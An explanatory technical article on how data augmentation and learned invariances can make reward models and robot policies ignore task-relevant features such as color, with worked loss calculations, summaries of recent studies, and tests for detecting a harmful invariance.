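Many reward models learn from comparisons, in which a person looks at two recordings of behavior and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model converts the reward model's total scores for the two recordings, R(τ₁) and R(τ₂), into a predicted probability that the person prefers the first:

$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\frac{e^{R(\tau_1)}}{e^{R(\tau_1)}+e^{R(\tau_2)}}=\sigma(d),\qquad d=R(\tau_1)-R(\tau_2),$$

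where σ(d) is shorthand for 1/(1+e⁻ᵈ). Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average of −log P over the choices people made. With natural logarithms, the unit of this loss is the nat.

Take two recordings that differ only in the color of the goal the robot reaches, and suppose people choose the red one 90% of the time. The expected loss per comparison is

$$L(d)=-0.9\log\sigma(d)-0.1\log\sigma(-d).$$

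The loss is smallest when d = log 9, or about 2.20. The model then predicts a 90% preference for red, and the loss is 0.325 nats. It can't reach zero because people choose blue one time in ten. If the reward has to be the same for both goals, d is 0, the predicted preference is 0.5, and the loss is 0.693 nats whichever recording the person picks.

The invariant model cannot close the gap of 0.368 nats per comparison, however many comparisons a designer collects. More comparisons do give a better estimate of how strongly people prefer red, so the designer can use the gap to test for a lost feature.

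Random hue shifts over the whole color wheel lead to the same result. If the designer recolors each recording separately, the colors in the training data carry no information about people's choices. Applying one shift to both recordings preserves the angle between the two hues, but a Bradley–Terry model can't use that angle because it scores each recording separately. Over many random shifts, every hue is preferred as often as it is rejected, so the score differences average to zero. Because L is convex, the average loss is then at least L(0), which is 0.693. A model that takes both recordings as input could achieve a lower loss by comparing the hues, as could a scoring model that inferred the shift from another object of known color.

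A soft penalty on the difference does less harm than an exact constraint. Adding λd² to the loss moves the minimum to the point where σ(d) + 2λd = 0.9. The red goal then scores 0.92 more than the blue one with λ = 0.1, and 0.18 more with λ = 1. The size of this lead matters because the policy is also optimized for other rewards. If finishing sooner is worth 0.5, the robot still goes to a distant red goal with λ = 0.1, but goes to a nearby blue one with λ = 1.

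A reward model that can't use color may also learn a substitute. Suppose the red goal is on the left in 80% of the comparisons. People choose the recording that ends on the left 74% of the time, and a model that rewards ending on the left lowers the loss to 0.573. If red were always on the left, the loss would fall to 0.325 and the gap would disappear. The policy would then go left wherever the red goal was.

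### Fine-tuning a reward with flips and rotations

*Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Koussios, Li and colleagues, 2026) deliberately teaches invariances to a vision-language model used as a reward model. The model maps images and text to vectors in a shared space, and the reward for an image is the cosine similarity between its vector and that of a written goal. Such rewards are noisy, and the method, SAFT, tries to reduce the noise while the policy trains, without true rewards or human labels. It changes only added parameters, about 0.2% of the model's total. The policies read the simulator's state instead of images, so a wrong transform could harm them only through the reward.

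For an image o, the designer supplies positive versions o⁺, which should earn the same reward, and negative versions o⁻, which should earn a different one. The loss is

$$L=\beta\,\mathrm{std}\big(r(o),r(o^+_1),\dots,r(o^+_p)\big)-(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{std}\big(r(o),r(o^-_1),\dots,r(o^-_n)\big),$$

where std is the standard deviation and β is 0.5 in the main experiments. The first term pulls the rewards of the positive versions together, and the second pushes those of the negative versions apart. Without the second term, a reward model could reach the minimum by giving every image the same score.

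| Task | Positive versions | Negative version |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Image mirrored left to right | Image flipped top to bottom |
| Reach | Image rotated by 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees each way | A past image from the same batch of experience |
| ReposeCube | Image rotated by 10, 20 and 30 degrees each way | Cube seen from the opposite side |
| MountainCar | None | None |

In CartPole, a pole that leans 15 degrees to the left is as good as one that leans 15 degrees to the right. Mirroring the image doesn't change the reward, but it reverses the correct push. A learned reward can therefore safely have some invariances, such as this one, that would ruin a policy.

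The top-to-bottom flip is more debatable. It contradicts the written goal of an upright pole, but the true reward that the team lists for CartPole penalizes only the pole's angular velocity. Taken literally, that reward is the same for a motionless pole whether it stands or hangs.

In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to reach a flag on the hill to the right. Koussios and colleagues found no valid positive transform for this task, because the reward depends on the car's horizontal position and no two distinct states earn the same amount. They list the true reward as x + 0.3, minus a small penalty for large actions. The standard track runs from x = −1.2 to x = 0.6, so x + 0.3 is the car's signed distance from the center of the track, and mirroring the position reverses its sign. A reward model trained to score mirrored positions the same could not use the car's side of the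 screen to measure progress, and would have to average the two values to zero.

However, mirroring the whole image also moves the flag, and a car next to the flag still matches the written goal, so a reward model that detected the flag might still work on mirrored images. The team avoided this question by using a different loss for MountainCar, one that encourages the reward to change in proportion to the state.

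Reach requires a robot arm to bring its hand to a target. A camera above the hand shows markers for both, and the reward depends on the distance between them as seen from above. Rotating the image doesn't change that distance. In ReposeCube, a robot hand has to turn a cube until a particular side faces up, and the written goal is "only the pink side of the cube is visible". Rotating the image preserves this goal too, since it doesn't change which side is visible.

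Hue jitter over the full color wheel would remove the color information that the ReposeCube goal depends on. The sides of a cube have the same shape, so a recolored image of the pink side looks like an image of some other side. Treating the original and recolored images as a positive pair would train the reward model to score them equally, and the hand would then receive full reward with the wrong side up.

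The negative examples would give only partial protection. Suppose a hue shift gives the pink side the color of the opposite side. The wrong positive and the correct negative are then the same image. With one of each and β = 0.5, the two terms of the loss cancel exactly, so training on that image neither preserves nor erases the difference in reward. The four neighboring sides would get even less protection, because the negative example for a face-on view of the pink side never shows them.

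### What the fine-tuning gained

Koussios and colleagues compared each learned reward with the true one using the EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) distance. Two reward functions can differ and still favor the same policies, for example if one is a scaled copy of the other. EPIC first removes differences in scale and in shaping, meaning bonuses that don't change which policy is best. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of situations. The distance is √((1−ρ)/2), so it is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

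| Task | EPIC distance before | EPIC distance after | Comparisons saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.431 | 0.278 | 5,608 |
| MountainCar | 0.311 | 0.233 | 670 |
| Reach | 0.344 | 0.313 | 13,516 |
| ReposeCube | 0.296 | 0.261 | 8,755 |

The improvements correspond to a rise in correlation from 0.63 to 0.85 on CartPole and from 0.76 to 0.80 on Reach. For ReposeCube, the team measured the distance over 10,000 random cube orientations. These show every side of the cube, so a reward that ignored color would have scored badly.

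The last column gives the number of comparisons that ordinary preference learning needed to match SAFT's performance. A program, rather than people, answered each comparison using the true reward. Each comparison was between two successive images from a training run. Such images usually differ very little, so far fewer comparisons might well have been enough if a person had compared more distinct situations. People would also make mistakes, though, which would raise the number.

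The main results also had a favorable starting point, because the team first trained the vision-language model on true rewards until it could partly solve each task. This kept the comparison controlled, and the later fine-tuning used no true rewards. With an off-the-shelf model, CartPole training succeeded only with SAFT. The fine-tuning roughly doubled training time, from 29 to 63 hours for ReposeCube.

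Koussios and colleagues chose the loss and the transforms separately for each environment, which they name as their main limitation. They hope later methods will discover suitable structure automatically. They expect harder tasks to combine requirements, such as a grasp that works at any rotation followed by placement at an exact position.

The ablations varied β, the number of states over which the MountainCar-style loss applies, the pretraining and the underlying model, but used only transforms the researchers believed to be valid. The lower EPIC distances are good evidence that correct invariances can improve a reward, but they don't show how much an incorrect one would harm it. Mirroring MountainCar or recoloring the cube would have been a simple way to test this.

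Other work on visual rewards also assumes that visual changes are harmless. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) introduces a reward model called DiTaR and measures how far the reward falls when the order of events in a recording is disrupted, and how stable it stays when the appearance changes. DiTaR's rewards shifted much less under visual changes than those of three other models. This stability is useful for a task defined by a sequence of events, but a reward that ignored color could do well on both measurements even if the task depended on color.

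### Ties between written answers

Reward models for chatbots read a question and an answer and produce a score. They are often too sensitive to features such as length or bullet points, which they learn to reward because better answers in the training data tended to have them. Srivastava and colleagues developed a method called Crome to remove such preferences by adding two kinds of artificial comparison to the training data.

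For the first kind, a language model identifies five attributes that determine the quality of an answer, such as factuality and relevance. It then rewrites answers to make them better or worse in one attribute at a time, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. For the second kind, Crome takes two existing answers, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels the pair a tie. Both answers are now useless, so a preference between them probably reflects length, formatting or style. If Δ is the difference in score between the two answers, the loss for a tie is

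$$L_{\text{tie}}=-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

The loss for a tie label is the Bradley–Terry loss for people who choose each answer half the time. Its minimum is 0.693 nats, at Δ = 0, where the two rewards are equal. Training on a tie label therefore pushes the two rewards toward equality, which was harmful in the red-and-blue example. Whether the label is useful depends on whether people really are indifferent.

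Suppose they aren't. People prefer one kind of answer 90% of the time, and the designer adds m wrong ties to n genuine comparisons of the same kind. The loss is smallest when the predicted preference is

$$\sigma(\Delta)=\frac{0.9\,n+0.5\,m}{n+m}.$$

With as many ties as comparisons, the prediction falls from 90% to 70%, and the difference in score falls from 2.20 to 0.85. With three ties for each comparison, the prediction is 60% and the difference 0.41. The better answer still scores higher, but a feature worth 0.5 can now outweigh what people care about. If the wrong feature is easy for a policy to exploit, training is more likely to make the policy exploit it than before the designer added the ties.

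Crome's unrelated questions make this kind of conflict less likely, because the reward model can learn that an attribute matters for a relevant answer but not for an irrelevant one. The assumption of indifference can still fail. If one answer to a question about baking bread explains how to build a weapon and another politely declines to help, neither helps with the bread, but many people would prefer the refusal. The results show no sign of such damage. On the safety part of RewardBench, a test of whether reward models rank answers correctly, the largest pairwise model's accuracy rose from 77.5% with plain training to 87.1% with Crome.

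Srivastava and colleagues also tried labeling an answer and its paraphrase a tie, which carries a more obvious risk. They warn that rewriting can accidentally change the quality of the content. If a paraphrase dropped a crucial "not", the tie label would train the reward model to score the answer the same with or without that word.

Crome's filter could increase the proportion of tie labels that are wrong. It keeps a tie only if a baseline reward model, trained on the original comparisons, gives one answer a probability above 0.7 of being preferred. This is sensible if the tie labels are right, because it concentrates training on pairs that the baseline gets wrong. But if people prefer one answer 90% of the time and the baseline has learned this preference, the filter keeps the wrong tie, while discarding ties between answers that the baseline already scores equally.

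The table gives accuracy in percent for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B, an open language model. RRM is an earlier augmentation method. The pairwise models take both answers as input together, and the Bradley–Terry models score each answer separately. The last column gives accuracy on a version of RewardBench with paraphrases, added punctuation and similar edits.

| Model type | Training | Held-out comparisons from the training collection | RewardBench | Edited RewardBench |
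|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Plain | 74.6 | 81.2 | 60.0 |
| Pairwise | RRM | 75.2 | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| Pairwise | Crome | 74.0 | 87.8 | 72.7 |
| Bradley–Terry | Plain | 74.6 | 79.1 | 61.5 |
| Bradley–Terry | RRM | 74.8 | 83.5 | 65.7 |
| Bradley–Terry | Crome | 74.0 | 85.5 | 69.8 |

Crome did best on both outside tests and worst, by a small margin, on comparisons like those it trained on. That small loss would be expected if the model had stopped using length and formatting, which help predict the labels in that collection, but also if some of the discarded features were things people legitimately wanted. Compared with plain training, accuracy on the ordinary chat questions in RewardBench fell by 0.3 to 1.5 points in all six combinations of base model and model type, while accuracy on the harder chat questions rose in all six. The ties evidently did much more good than harm overall.

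An ablation compared several kinds of tie, and every kind improved on training without ties. None of the variants deliberately labeled a real difference in quality as a tie, so Crome, like SAFT, does not measure the harm from a wrong judgment.

### Color-defined goals in imitation learning

Two studies of imitation learning include tasks whose goals depend on color. Both use generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy alongside a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish the policy's behavior from the demonstrator's. The policy earns reward for behavior that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. A discriminator that ignored color would reward a policy for correctly moving blocks of the wrong color. Both teams augmented only the discriminator's images, which imposed the invariance directly on the reward. They left the policy's images unaugmented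 because GAIL trained unreliably otherwise.

*The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) introduces a set of two-dimensional tasks in which a small robot pushes colored blocks. In MatchRegions, the robot must push blocks into a region of the same color. In FixColour, it must remove the one block that doesn't match its region, and in ClusterColour, it must group blocks by color. Human demonstrations all start from one fixed scene, and test versions of each task change one thing, such as the colors. The table gives GAIL's average scores, where 1 is perfect.

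| Task | Original scene, augmented | Original scene, not augmented | New colors, augmented | New colors, not augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatchRegions | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| FixColour | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| ClusterColour | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Augmentation helped or made little difference, even though it included color jitter. The jitter rotated colors by at most 0.15 radians (8.6 degrees) in either direction, far too little to turn a red block into a blue one. The augmentations also included small shifts, small rotations and pixel noise, and Toyer and colleagues did not test color jitter by itself. In behavioral cloning, they tried jitter and noise without shifts and rotations. That combination scored 0.34 on MatchRegions with new colors, compared with 0.35 without augmentation.

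High scores in the original scene are weak evidence that the policies use color. In FixColour, the robot drove a similar forward arc wherever it started, which knocks out the right block as long as that block never moves. With new colors, the score dropped from 0.99 to 0.25. The policies had mostly learned a movement instead of a rule about color, so jitter had little color-based behavior to damage.

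*An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation*, the later study by Chen, Toyer and colleagues, used some of the same tasks and added others. In MoveToRegion, the robot only has to drive into a region of any color. In Finger Spin, a simulated finger has to keep an object spinning, and scores can reach the hundreds.

| Task | Cloning, augmented | Cloning, not augmented | GAIL, augmented | GAIL, not augmented |
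|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatchRegions | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| MoveToRegion | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Finger Spin | 730 | 940 | 868 | 0 |

Augmentation again improved performance on MatchRegions, the task defined by color. It hurt behavioral cloning on Finger Spin. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the rotation augmentation, because the best action depends on the finger's angle. But GAIL failed completely on the same task until the team augmented the discriminator's images.

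This is probably because the two networks need different information. The policy needs the exact angle, and in GAIL it received unaltered images. The discriminator could work without the exact angle, and augmentation stopped it from identifying demonstrations by incidental details. As with mirrored images of CartPole, a transform that harms a policy can be harmless or even necessary in a reward, so the designer has to judge it separately for each.

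The evidence from GAIL applies only loosely to other learned rewards. Chen and colleagues point out that a discriminator generally doesn't converge to a valid reward function for the task. The discriminator also keeps changing as the policy improves, whereas a designer may train a preference model once and use it for many policies.

Chen and colleagues' explanation for weak results elsewhere in their study supports the calculation for red and blue goals. They pretrained networks with several methods that learn image features without labels. One method, which learns to match two augmented versions of the same image, mostly learned features of the background in the video game CoinRun and missed obstacles and gold. They conclude that such methods do poorly when their built-in assumptions don't fit the task, however much data is available.

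### Letting demonstrations decide what to ignore

Designers can also try to infer the irrelevant features from data instead of naming them. In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) do this by keeping each expert's demonstrations separate. They assume that all the experts pursue the same goal but differ in how they prefer to reach it. Their method favors reward features that predict behavior equally well for every expert over features that work for only some. Policies trained on these rewards performed better when the simulated physics changed.

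This removes the need to pick a transform, but the designer still has to decide that differences between experts are irrelevant. If one worker puts parts in a red tray and another puts them in a blue one, the method may treat tray color as a personal habit. That would be a mistake if the first worker was sorting defective parts and the second was not. The designer would have merged two tasks, and the learned reward would be invariant to the feature that separates them.

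*Beyond Pixels* (2026) replaces the visual reward model with a symbolic formula, derived from properties that stay the same across as few as five demonstrations. On a real robot, the same formula worked for new positions, viewpoints and objects. If all five demonstrations used a red tray, they would not show whether the color was part of the goal, and a formula that omits color can't reward it. But a formula is short enough for a person to read, so the omission should be easier to find than in a neural network.

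## Tests that reveal a harmful invariance

Ordinary evaluation can miss a harmful invariance, because ignoring a feature doesn't lower a policy's score if no test task requires that feature. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action (VLA) model that never received an instruction. It succeeded in 44.6% of trials on 24 simulated tabletop tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, compared with 47.8% for a version trained with instructions. The test scenes closely resembled the training scenes, so the model could usually infer the task from the image alone.

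The team also compared the two versions on four groups of LIBERO tasks.

| Task group | Trained without instructions | Trained with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO-Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO-Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In the first three groups, each scene has only one task. In LIBERO-Goal, several tasks share the same scene, and only the instruction indicates whether a bowl goes in the drawer or on the stove. The version without instructions averages 71.4% over the four groups, which looks like the score of a mediocre policy that does receive them.

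Lian and colleagues explain the pattern with an inequality:

$$I(\ell;a\mid v)\;\le\;H(\ell\mid v).$$

The left side measures how much the action a depends on the instruction ℓ for a given image v. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains given the image. If the image determines the instruction, both sides are zero, and success rates can't reveal whether the policy uses instructions. Likewise, a test can expose color-blindness only if the correct action depends on the color and the rest of the input leaves the color uncertain. A task with one ball that is always red meets neither condition.

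### Counterfactual pairs

The most direct test uses counterfactual pairs, which differ only in one chosen feature. The designer works out how the action or reward should differ within each pair and counts how often the output changes that way. For the two-ball task, a pair shows the same scene with the colors swapped, and the policy should reach to the opposite side.

A policy that responds to every change could also score well, so the designer needs other pairs in which the output should stay the same. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses both kinds of pair to test models that score how well a caption fits an image. It measures how much paraphrasing the caption changes the score, and how often the true caption outscores one with a wrong object, color or number, which would happen about 50% of the time by chance.

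The same test works for a reward model if a delivery to the red tray replaces the true caption and a delivery to the blue tray replaces the false one. The average difference in score matters as well as how often the red tray scores higher. A model that always scored the red tray 0.001 higher would have a perfect rate, but almost any other reward could outweigh that difference.

Success rates are a poor measure of the response, because a second attempt may succeed by luck. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) reran 390 failed robot episodes from three general-purpose VLAs. A new random seed recovered 28.2% of them, a written correction 12.8%, and a correction that gave the opposite advice 11.8%. Without the other two conditions, the 12.8% could have been mistaken for evidence that the corrections worked.

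Park and colleagues then retrained five kinds of VLA on more detailed instructions. The robots moved in the direction named in a correction in about 84% of episodes, up from about 53%, where chance is 50%. Task success did not consistently rise, so measuring the direction of movement revealed a change that the success rate did not show.

### Left and right as a worked example

*Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how many controls a counterfactual test can need. The paper studies models that divide an image into patches and attach a code for row and column to each patch. The test mirrors the column code, so that a patch in column w of W receives the code for column W − 1 − w, and leaves the pixels unchanged. If a model takes left and right from this code, it should answer as if someone had flipped the image.

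The team compared each answer with the model's own answer to an image that was actually flipped, so the test works even when the model is wrong. The table covers 383 questions about which of two objects is further left or right.

| Model | Mirrored code gives the flipped-image answer | Original answer already matches it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 93.2% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 89.6% | 6.3% |
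| InternVL3-2B | 84.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 87.5% | 46.0% |

When a question has only two possible answers, any disturbance that changes the answer looks like a successful mirroring. To check for this, Cui and colleagues applied the same edit to questions about above and below. The edit changed only 3.1% to 7.8% of the answers to questions that the models had answered correctly for both the original and the flipped image, so it had not simply broken the models.

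They also shuffled the columns in other ways. Shuffles that reversed the order of the two objects changed 60% to 74% of left–right answers, but shuffles that preserved the order still changed 19% to 50%. The answers therefore tend to follow the objects' order in the code, but part of the effect comes from the disruption that shuffling causes. On a second benchmark, which also offered "on" and "under" as options, mirroring the code changed nearly every left–right answer. Between 72.1% and 94.9% of answers moved to the opposite side, and most of the rest went to "on" or "under", which mirroring cannot explain.

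The smallest Qwen model's 87.5% is also misleading because the model was biased toward "left", which it answered to 71.0% of the questions although it was correct for only 47.8%. Mirroring changed all of its correct "right" answers but only 62.2% of its correct "left" ones, so part of the apparent effect came from this bias.

Each control has a counterpart in the two-ball task. The designer can recolor the bin, which should not change the reach, and can tint both balls slightly without swapping them. Adding a third ball of another color distinguishes a correct switch from a random one. Counting left-to-right and right-to-left switches separately exposes a policy that drifts toward one side.

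### Removing the feature at test time

Removing a feature is easier than constructing pairs. The designer converts the images to gray, covers a region or deletes the instruction, and measures the change in success. The grayscale results for LIBERO showed two limits of this test. A policy may still use a feature that it can work without, and success may fall only because the altered input is unfamiliar.

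*When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?* reports a harsh and a milder version of this test. Blacking out the camera on a robot's wrist lowered success by 56.2 percentage points, and moving the target by 10 cm in that camera's view lowered it by 33.3 points. The smaller drop is better evidence that the policy uses what the camera shows, because the altered image still looks like a normal scene.

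Comparing policies trained differently reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because they all receive the same unfamiliar image. In that study, some policies were trained on images recolored identically for both cameras, and others on images recolored separately for each camera. Blacking out the wrist camera hurt both groups by similar amounts, with a difference of 1.0 point and an uncertainty range that included zero. Separate recoloring had evidently not taught the policies to ignore that camera.

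A finer measurement compares the model's full output distributions before and after the removal. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of an image relevant to a question and computed

$$\mathrm{VSI}=\mathrm{KL}\big(f(\cdot\mid x,q)\,\|\,f(\cdot\mid x_\sigma,q)\big),$$

where f gives the probabilities of the next word, q is the question, and x_σ is the blurred version of image x. Across six vision-language models and three benchmarks, between 40% and 97% of questions had a value below 0.05, meaning that the blur hardly affected the output.

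Lower sensitivity did not always come with more errors, however. On a test of whether objects are present, one model had an error rate of 10.5% on the fifth of questions where it was least sensitive and zero on the fifth where it was most sensitive. On a test of basic visual features, its error rate was lower on the least sensitive fifth (15.0%) than on the most sensitive fifth (25.0%). Removal can show what a model ignores, but the designer still has to determine whether the task needs it.

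### Sorting failures by cause

Robot trials give more information if the designer records why each one failed. The share of failures that involve the wrong color can be a misleading summary. The counts below come from the percentages that Watanabe and colleagues reported for 80 two-ball trials per row. The last column leaves out all other failures, such as missed grasps.

| Policy and lighting | Successes | Wrong ball | Other failures | Wrong ball, share of failures | Right ball, share of successes and wrong-ball grasps |
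|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, original images, ordinary light | 63 | 2 | 15 | 11.8% | 97% |
| SmolVLA, any hue, ordinary light | 39 | 37 | 4 | 90.2% | 51% |
| SmolVLA, original images, altered light | 17 | 14 | 49 | 22.2% | 55% |
| SmolVLA, hue fixed, altered light | 71 | 2 | 7 | 22.2% | 97% |
| π0.5, original images, ordinary light | 38 | 35 | 7 | 83.3% | 52% |

Two rows have the same 22.2% share of failures, but one policy chose the right ball 97% of the time and the other chose at close to chance. The second policy's many missed grasps hid how often it confused the colors, so the last column is the better measure of color discrimination.

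The column also shows color confusion in two policies trained without augmentation, one under colored light and the other, π0.5, even under ordinary light. Sorting failures can therefore show that a policy confuses colors, but not that a transform caused the confusion.

### Retraining with one transform left out

The designer can find the cause by retraining the policy with one transform removed and everything else unchanged. Watanabe and colleagues used this method to trace SmolVLA's color confusion to the hue shifts, and the effect was too large to attribute to chance.

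Smaller differences are harder to interpret, because retraining alone can change the result. The two-camera study retrained 14 policies under a condition it had already tested, and average success rose by 5.7 points, with a rise of 32.5 on one task. Adding brightness and white-balance jitter raised success by 1.9 points, well within that variation. Each condition needs several training runs unless the effect is very large.

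A result may also not hold for another kind of network. Grooten and Vanschoren found that vision-language-action models did best when only the critic received augmented images, the opposite of what Almuzairee and colleagues concluded for small convolutional policies. The designer should run the comparison on the architecture that will control the robot.

Removing one transform at a time can miss damage that two transforms cause independently. If a simulator gives every part a random color and training also applies hue jitter, the designer has to remove both to restore the policy's use of color.

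### Checking labeled data before training

The error bounds of Wang and colleagues suggest a test that requires no policy at all. The designer groups labeled examples that the transform could turn into one another and counts how many disagree with the majority label in their group. For N examples in total, the estimated dissent is

$$\hat k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{O}\Big(n_O-\max_y n_{O,y}\Big),$$

where n_O is the number of examples in orbit O and n_{O,y} is the number of those with label y. With 50 red and 50 green images of the single signal light, all 100 fall in one orbit under full hue rotation, and the estimate matches the theoretical value of 0.5.

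Real photographs rarely match so neatly. If the designer groups them loosely, scenes that differ in other ways end up together and the estimate is too high. Strict grouping leaves few examples in each orbit, which makes the estimate too low. If an orbit's true labels are evenly split, the expected estimate is 0.38 with ten examples, 0.25 with two and zero with one. A low estimate from small groups therefore doesn't show that the invariance is harmless.

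*To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) avoids the grouping by training a small classifier to tell original examples from randomly transformed ones. If the original data already contain every version equally often, the classifier can only guess. If a light is red or green and the transform picks one of twelve hues, the best possible accuracy is 1 − 2/24, or 91.7%.

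That score would be the same for a traffic signal and a decorative lamp, because the classifier doesn't use labels. Lawrence and colleagues found that several standard collections of molecules and 3D shapes were far from symmetric, yet methods that assume symmetry still helped on some of them. They therefore add a measure that depends on the task:

$$t=\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rot}}}{\mathcal{L}}.$$

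Here 𝓛 is the error when a network predicts the label only from an example's position in its orbit, and 𝓛_rot is the error after random transforms make that position uninformative. For hue, the position is the color itself. The ratio 𝓛_rot/𝓛 is large for the traffic signal and close to 1 for the lamp.

This test can miss a feature that matters only in combination with others. In the two-ball task, color alone does not predict the direction of the reach, because the correct ball depends on the instruction. The designer would have to give the predictor the instruction and each ball's position in both conditions.

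### Preference loss above annotator noise

For a reward model trained on comparisons, the designer can check whether the loss stays above the level that human disagreement explains. The test needs pairs of recordings that differ only in the suspect feature, with at least two people judging each pair. Suppose the feature is color and each person prefers the red version with probability 0.9. Two people then agree 82% of the time, and the designer can calculate from that rate that the lowest achievable loss is 0.325 nats. A model that can't use color can't get below 0.693 nats.

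About 100 such comparisons are enough to detect a gap this large, because the standard error of a well-calibrated model's average loss would be about 0.07. The ordinary validation loss is much less useful, because if color decides only 2% of the comparisons, the gap shrinks to 0.007 nats, which is too small to distinguish from other sources of error.

A high loss can also come from overconfidence. Suppose a model correctly prefers red but assigns that choice a probability of 0.999. The one case in ten where people choose blue then adds a large loss, which raises the average to 0.692, almost exactly that of a color-blind model. Comparing the scores of the two recordings distinguishes the models, because the color-blind model scores both the same, while the overconfident model's scores differ by about 6.9.

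### Asking people whether the reward should change

Before training, a designer can show people an original image and its transformed copy, along with the goal, and ask whether both should get the same reward. The question has to be about the reward rather than the appearance, since anyone can see that a recolored image looks different.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made a similar choice in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. To compare human perception with neural networks, they asked people which category an image belonged to, rather than whether two images looked identical, because people can notice differences that don't matter for the task.

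People should see the images at the resolution the network receives, or their answers may rely on details the network never gets. The sample should include the strongest setting of each transform, which random draws may miss. Testing a policy also requires a separate question about the correct action, because the two answers can differ, as they do for mirrored images of CartPole.

### Searching for invariances nobody suspected

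The tests so far require the designer to name a suspect feature or transform. Other research looks for inputs that a network treats alike even though people do not.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built an image classifier that can run in reverse. Its final layer contains the scores for 1,000 categories and many other numbers that do not affect the classification. The researchers combined the scores from one image with the unused numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second image but received exactly the same category probabilities as the first. They found the same failure in an ordinary network by using gradient descent to search for such images.

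They call this excessive invariance and attribute it partly to the standard training loss. Once a few features predict the label, the loss does not train the network to use the others. Training for robustness can make the problem worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to withstand small perturbations were more likely than undefended ones to give the same answer after the true label had changed.

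Feather and colleagues generated metamers for neural networks, which are different inputs that produce nearly the same internal activity. They started from random noise and adjusted it until it produced activity at a chosen layer that matched the activity from a natural image. A match counted only if it was much closer than that between random pairs of training examples and the network classified both inputs the same way. In all ten image networks tested, people recognized fewer metamers from later layers, and at the last layers their accuracy was close to chance among 16 categories.

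*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a search that changes an image as much as possible while holding the model's response constant. It finds images more distant from the original than the metamer procedure does. A designer could adapt this search to a reward model by starting from a successful scene and holding its reward constant. If the color of the target tray changes freely during the search, the model does not use that color.

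However, many of the images such searches find could never come from a robot's camera, and ordinary networks have metamers too. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that images matched across several networks can be recognizable, which suggests that many of these invariances are specific to a single network. To attribute an invariance to augmentation, the designer should compare networks trained with and without the transform and search only realistic changes, such as the color of a rendered object.

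### Why similar representations are weak evidence

Because robot trials are slow, a designer might instead transform an image and measure how much the network's features change. A small change does not show that the network has kept the information it needs, because features that have lost color entirely also stay the same when the color changes.

Features can also move only slightly and still keep the information. Suppose one feature encodes color on a scale of 0.01 and others encode position on a scale of 10. Changing the color barely moves the features overall, but a later layer can still recover the color exactly. The two-camera study corrects for scale by dividing the distance between appearances of one scene by the distance between different scenes. Even with this correction, a low ratio is desirable only if appearance is irrelevant to the task.

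More elaborate similarity scores have the same weakness. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) studies centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities among many examples before and after a transform. In a toy test, relabeling a network's outputs lowered the score from 1 to 0.04 without destroying any information, so a low score doesn't prove that information was lost. A color-blind representation contains no hue information, yet it gets the maximum score of 1 under a hue shift because the shift doesn't change it.

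Similar features may also be useless to the rest of the model. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) found that several image encoders produce similar features for a letter and a slightly rotated copy. But when they asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether rotating one printed letter could produce another, it recognized only 2.1% of the true matches.

Even if a direct test finds the information in a model's features, the model may not use it. Zhang trained simple classifiers on the features of each model's image encoder, using 83 questions for which blurring had hardly changed one model's output. The classifiers distinguished blurred images from clean ones with 72% to 79% accuracy, but the models' answers changed for only 2% to 11% of the questions. In the ball-picking experiment, the color-blind copy of SmolVLA and the copy that could tell red from blue had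 the same frozen image encoder, so a test of the encoder alone could not distinguish the two copies.

### A checklist for sorting two colors

Suppose a robot must put red parts in the left tray and blue parts in the right one. The parts have the same shape, and a learned reward scores each delivery. The checks that take the least effort come first.

1. **Ask people.** Show them originals and copies at the strongest setting of each transform. Ask whether the part still belongs in the same tray and whether the same delivery deserves the same reward. Narrow or drop any transform that gets a "no".
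2. **Check the labels.** Train a small classifier to predict the tray from the part's hue, before and after the transform. If accuracy falls toward 50%, the transform removes what the task needs.
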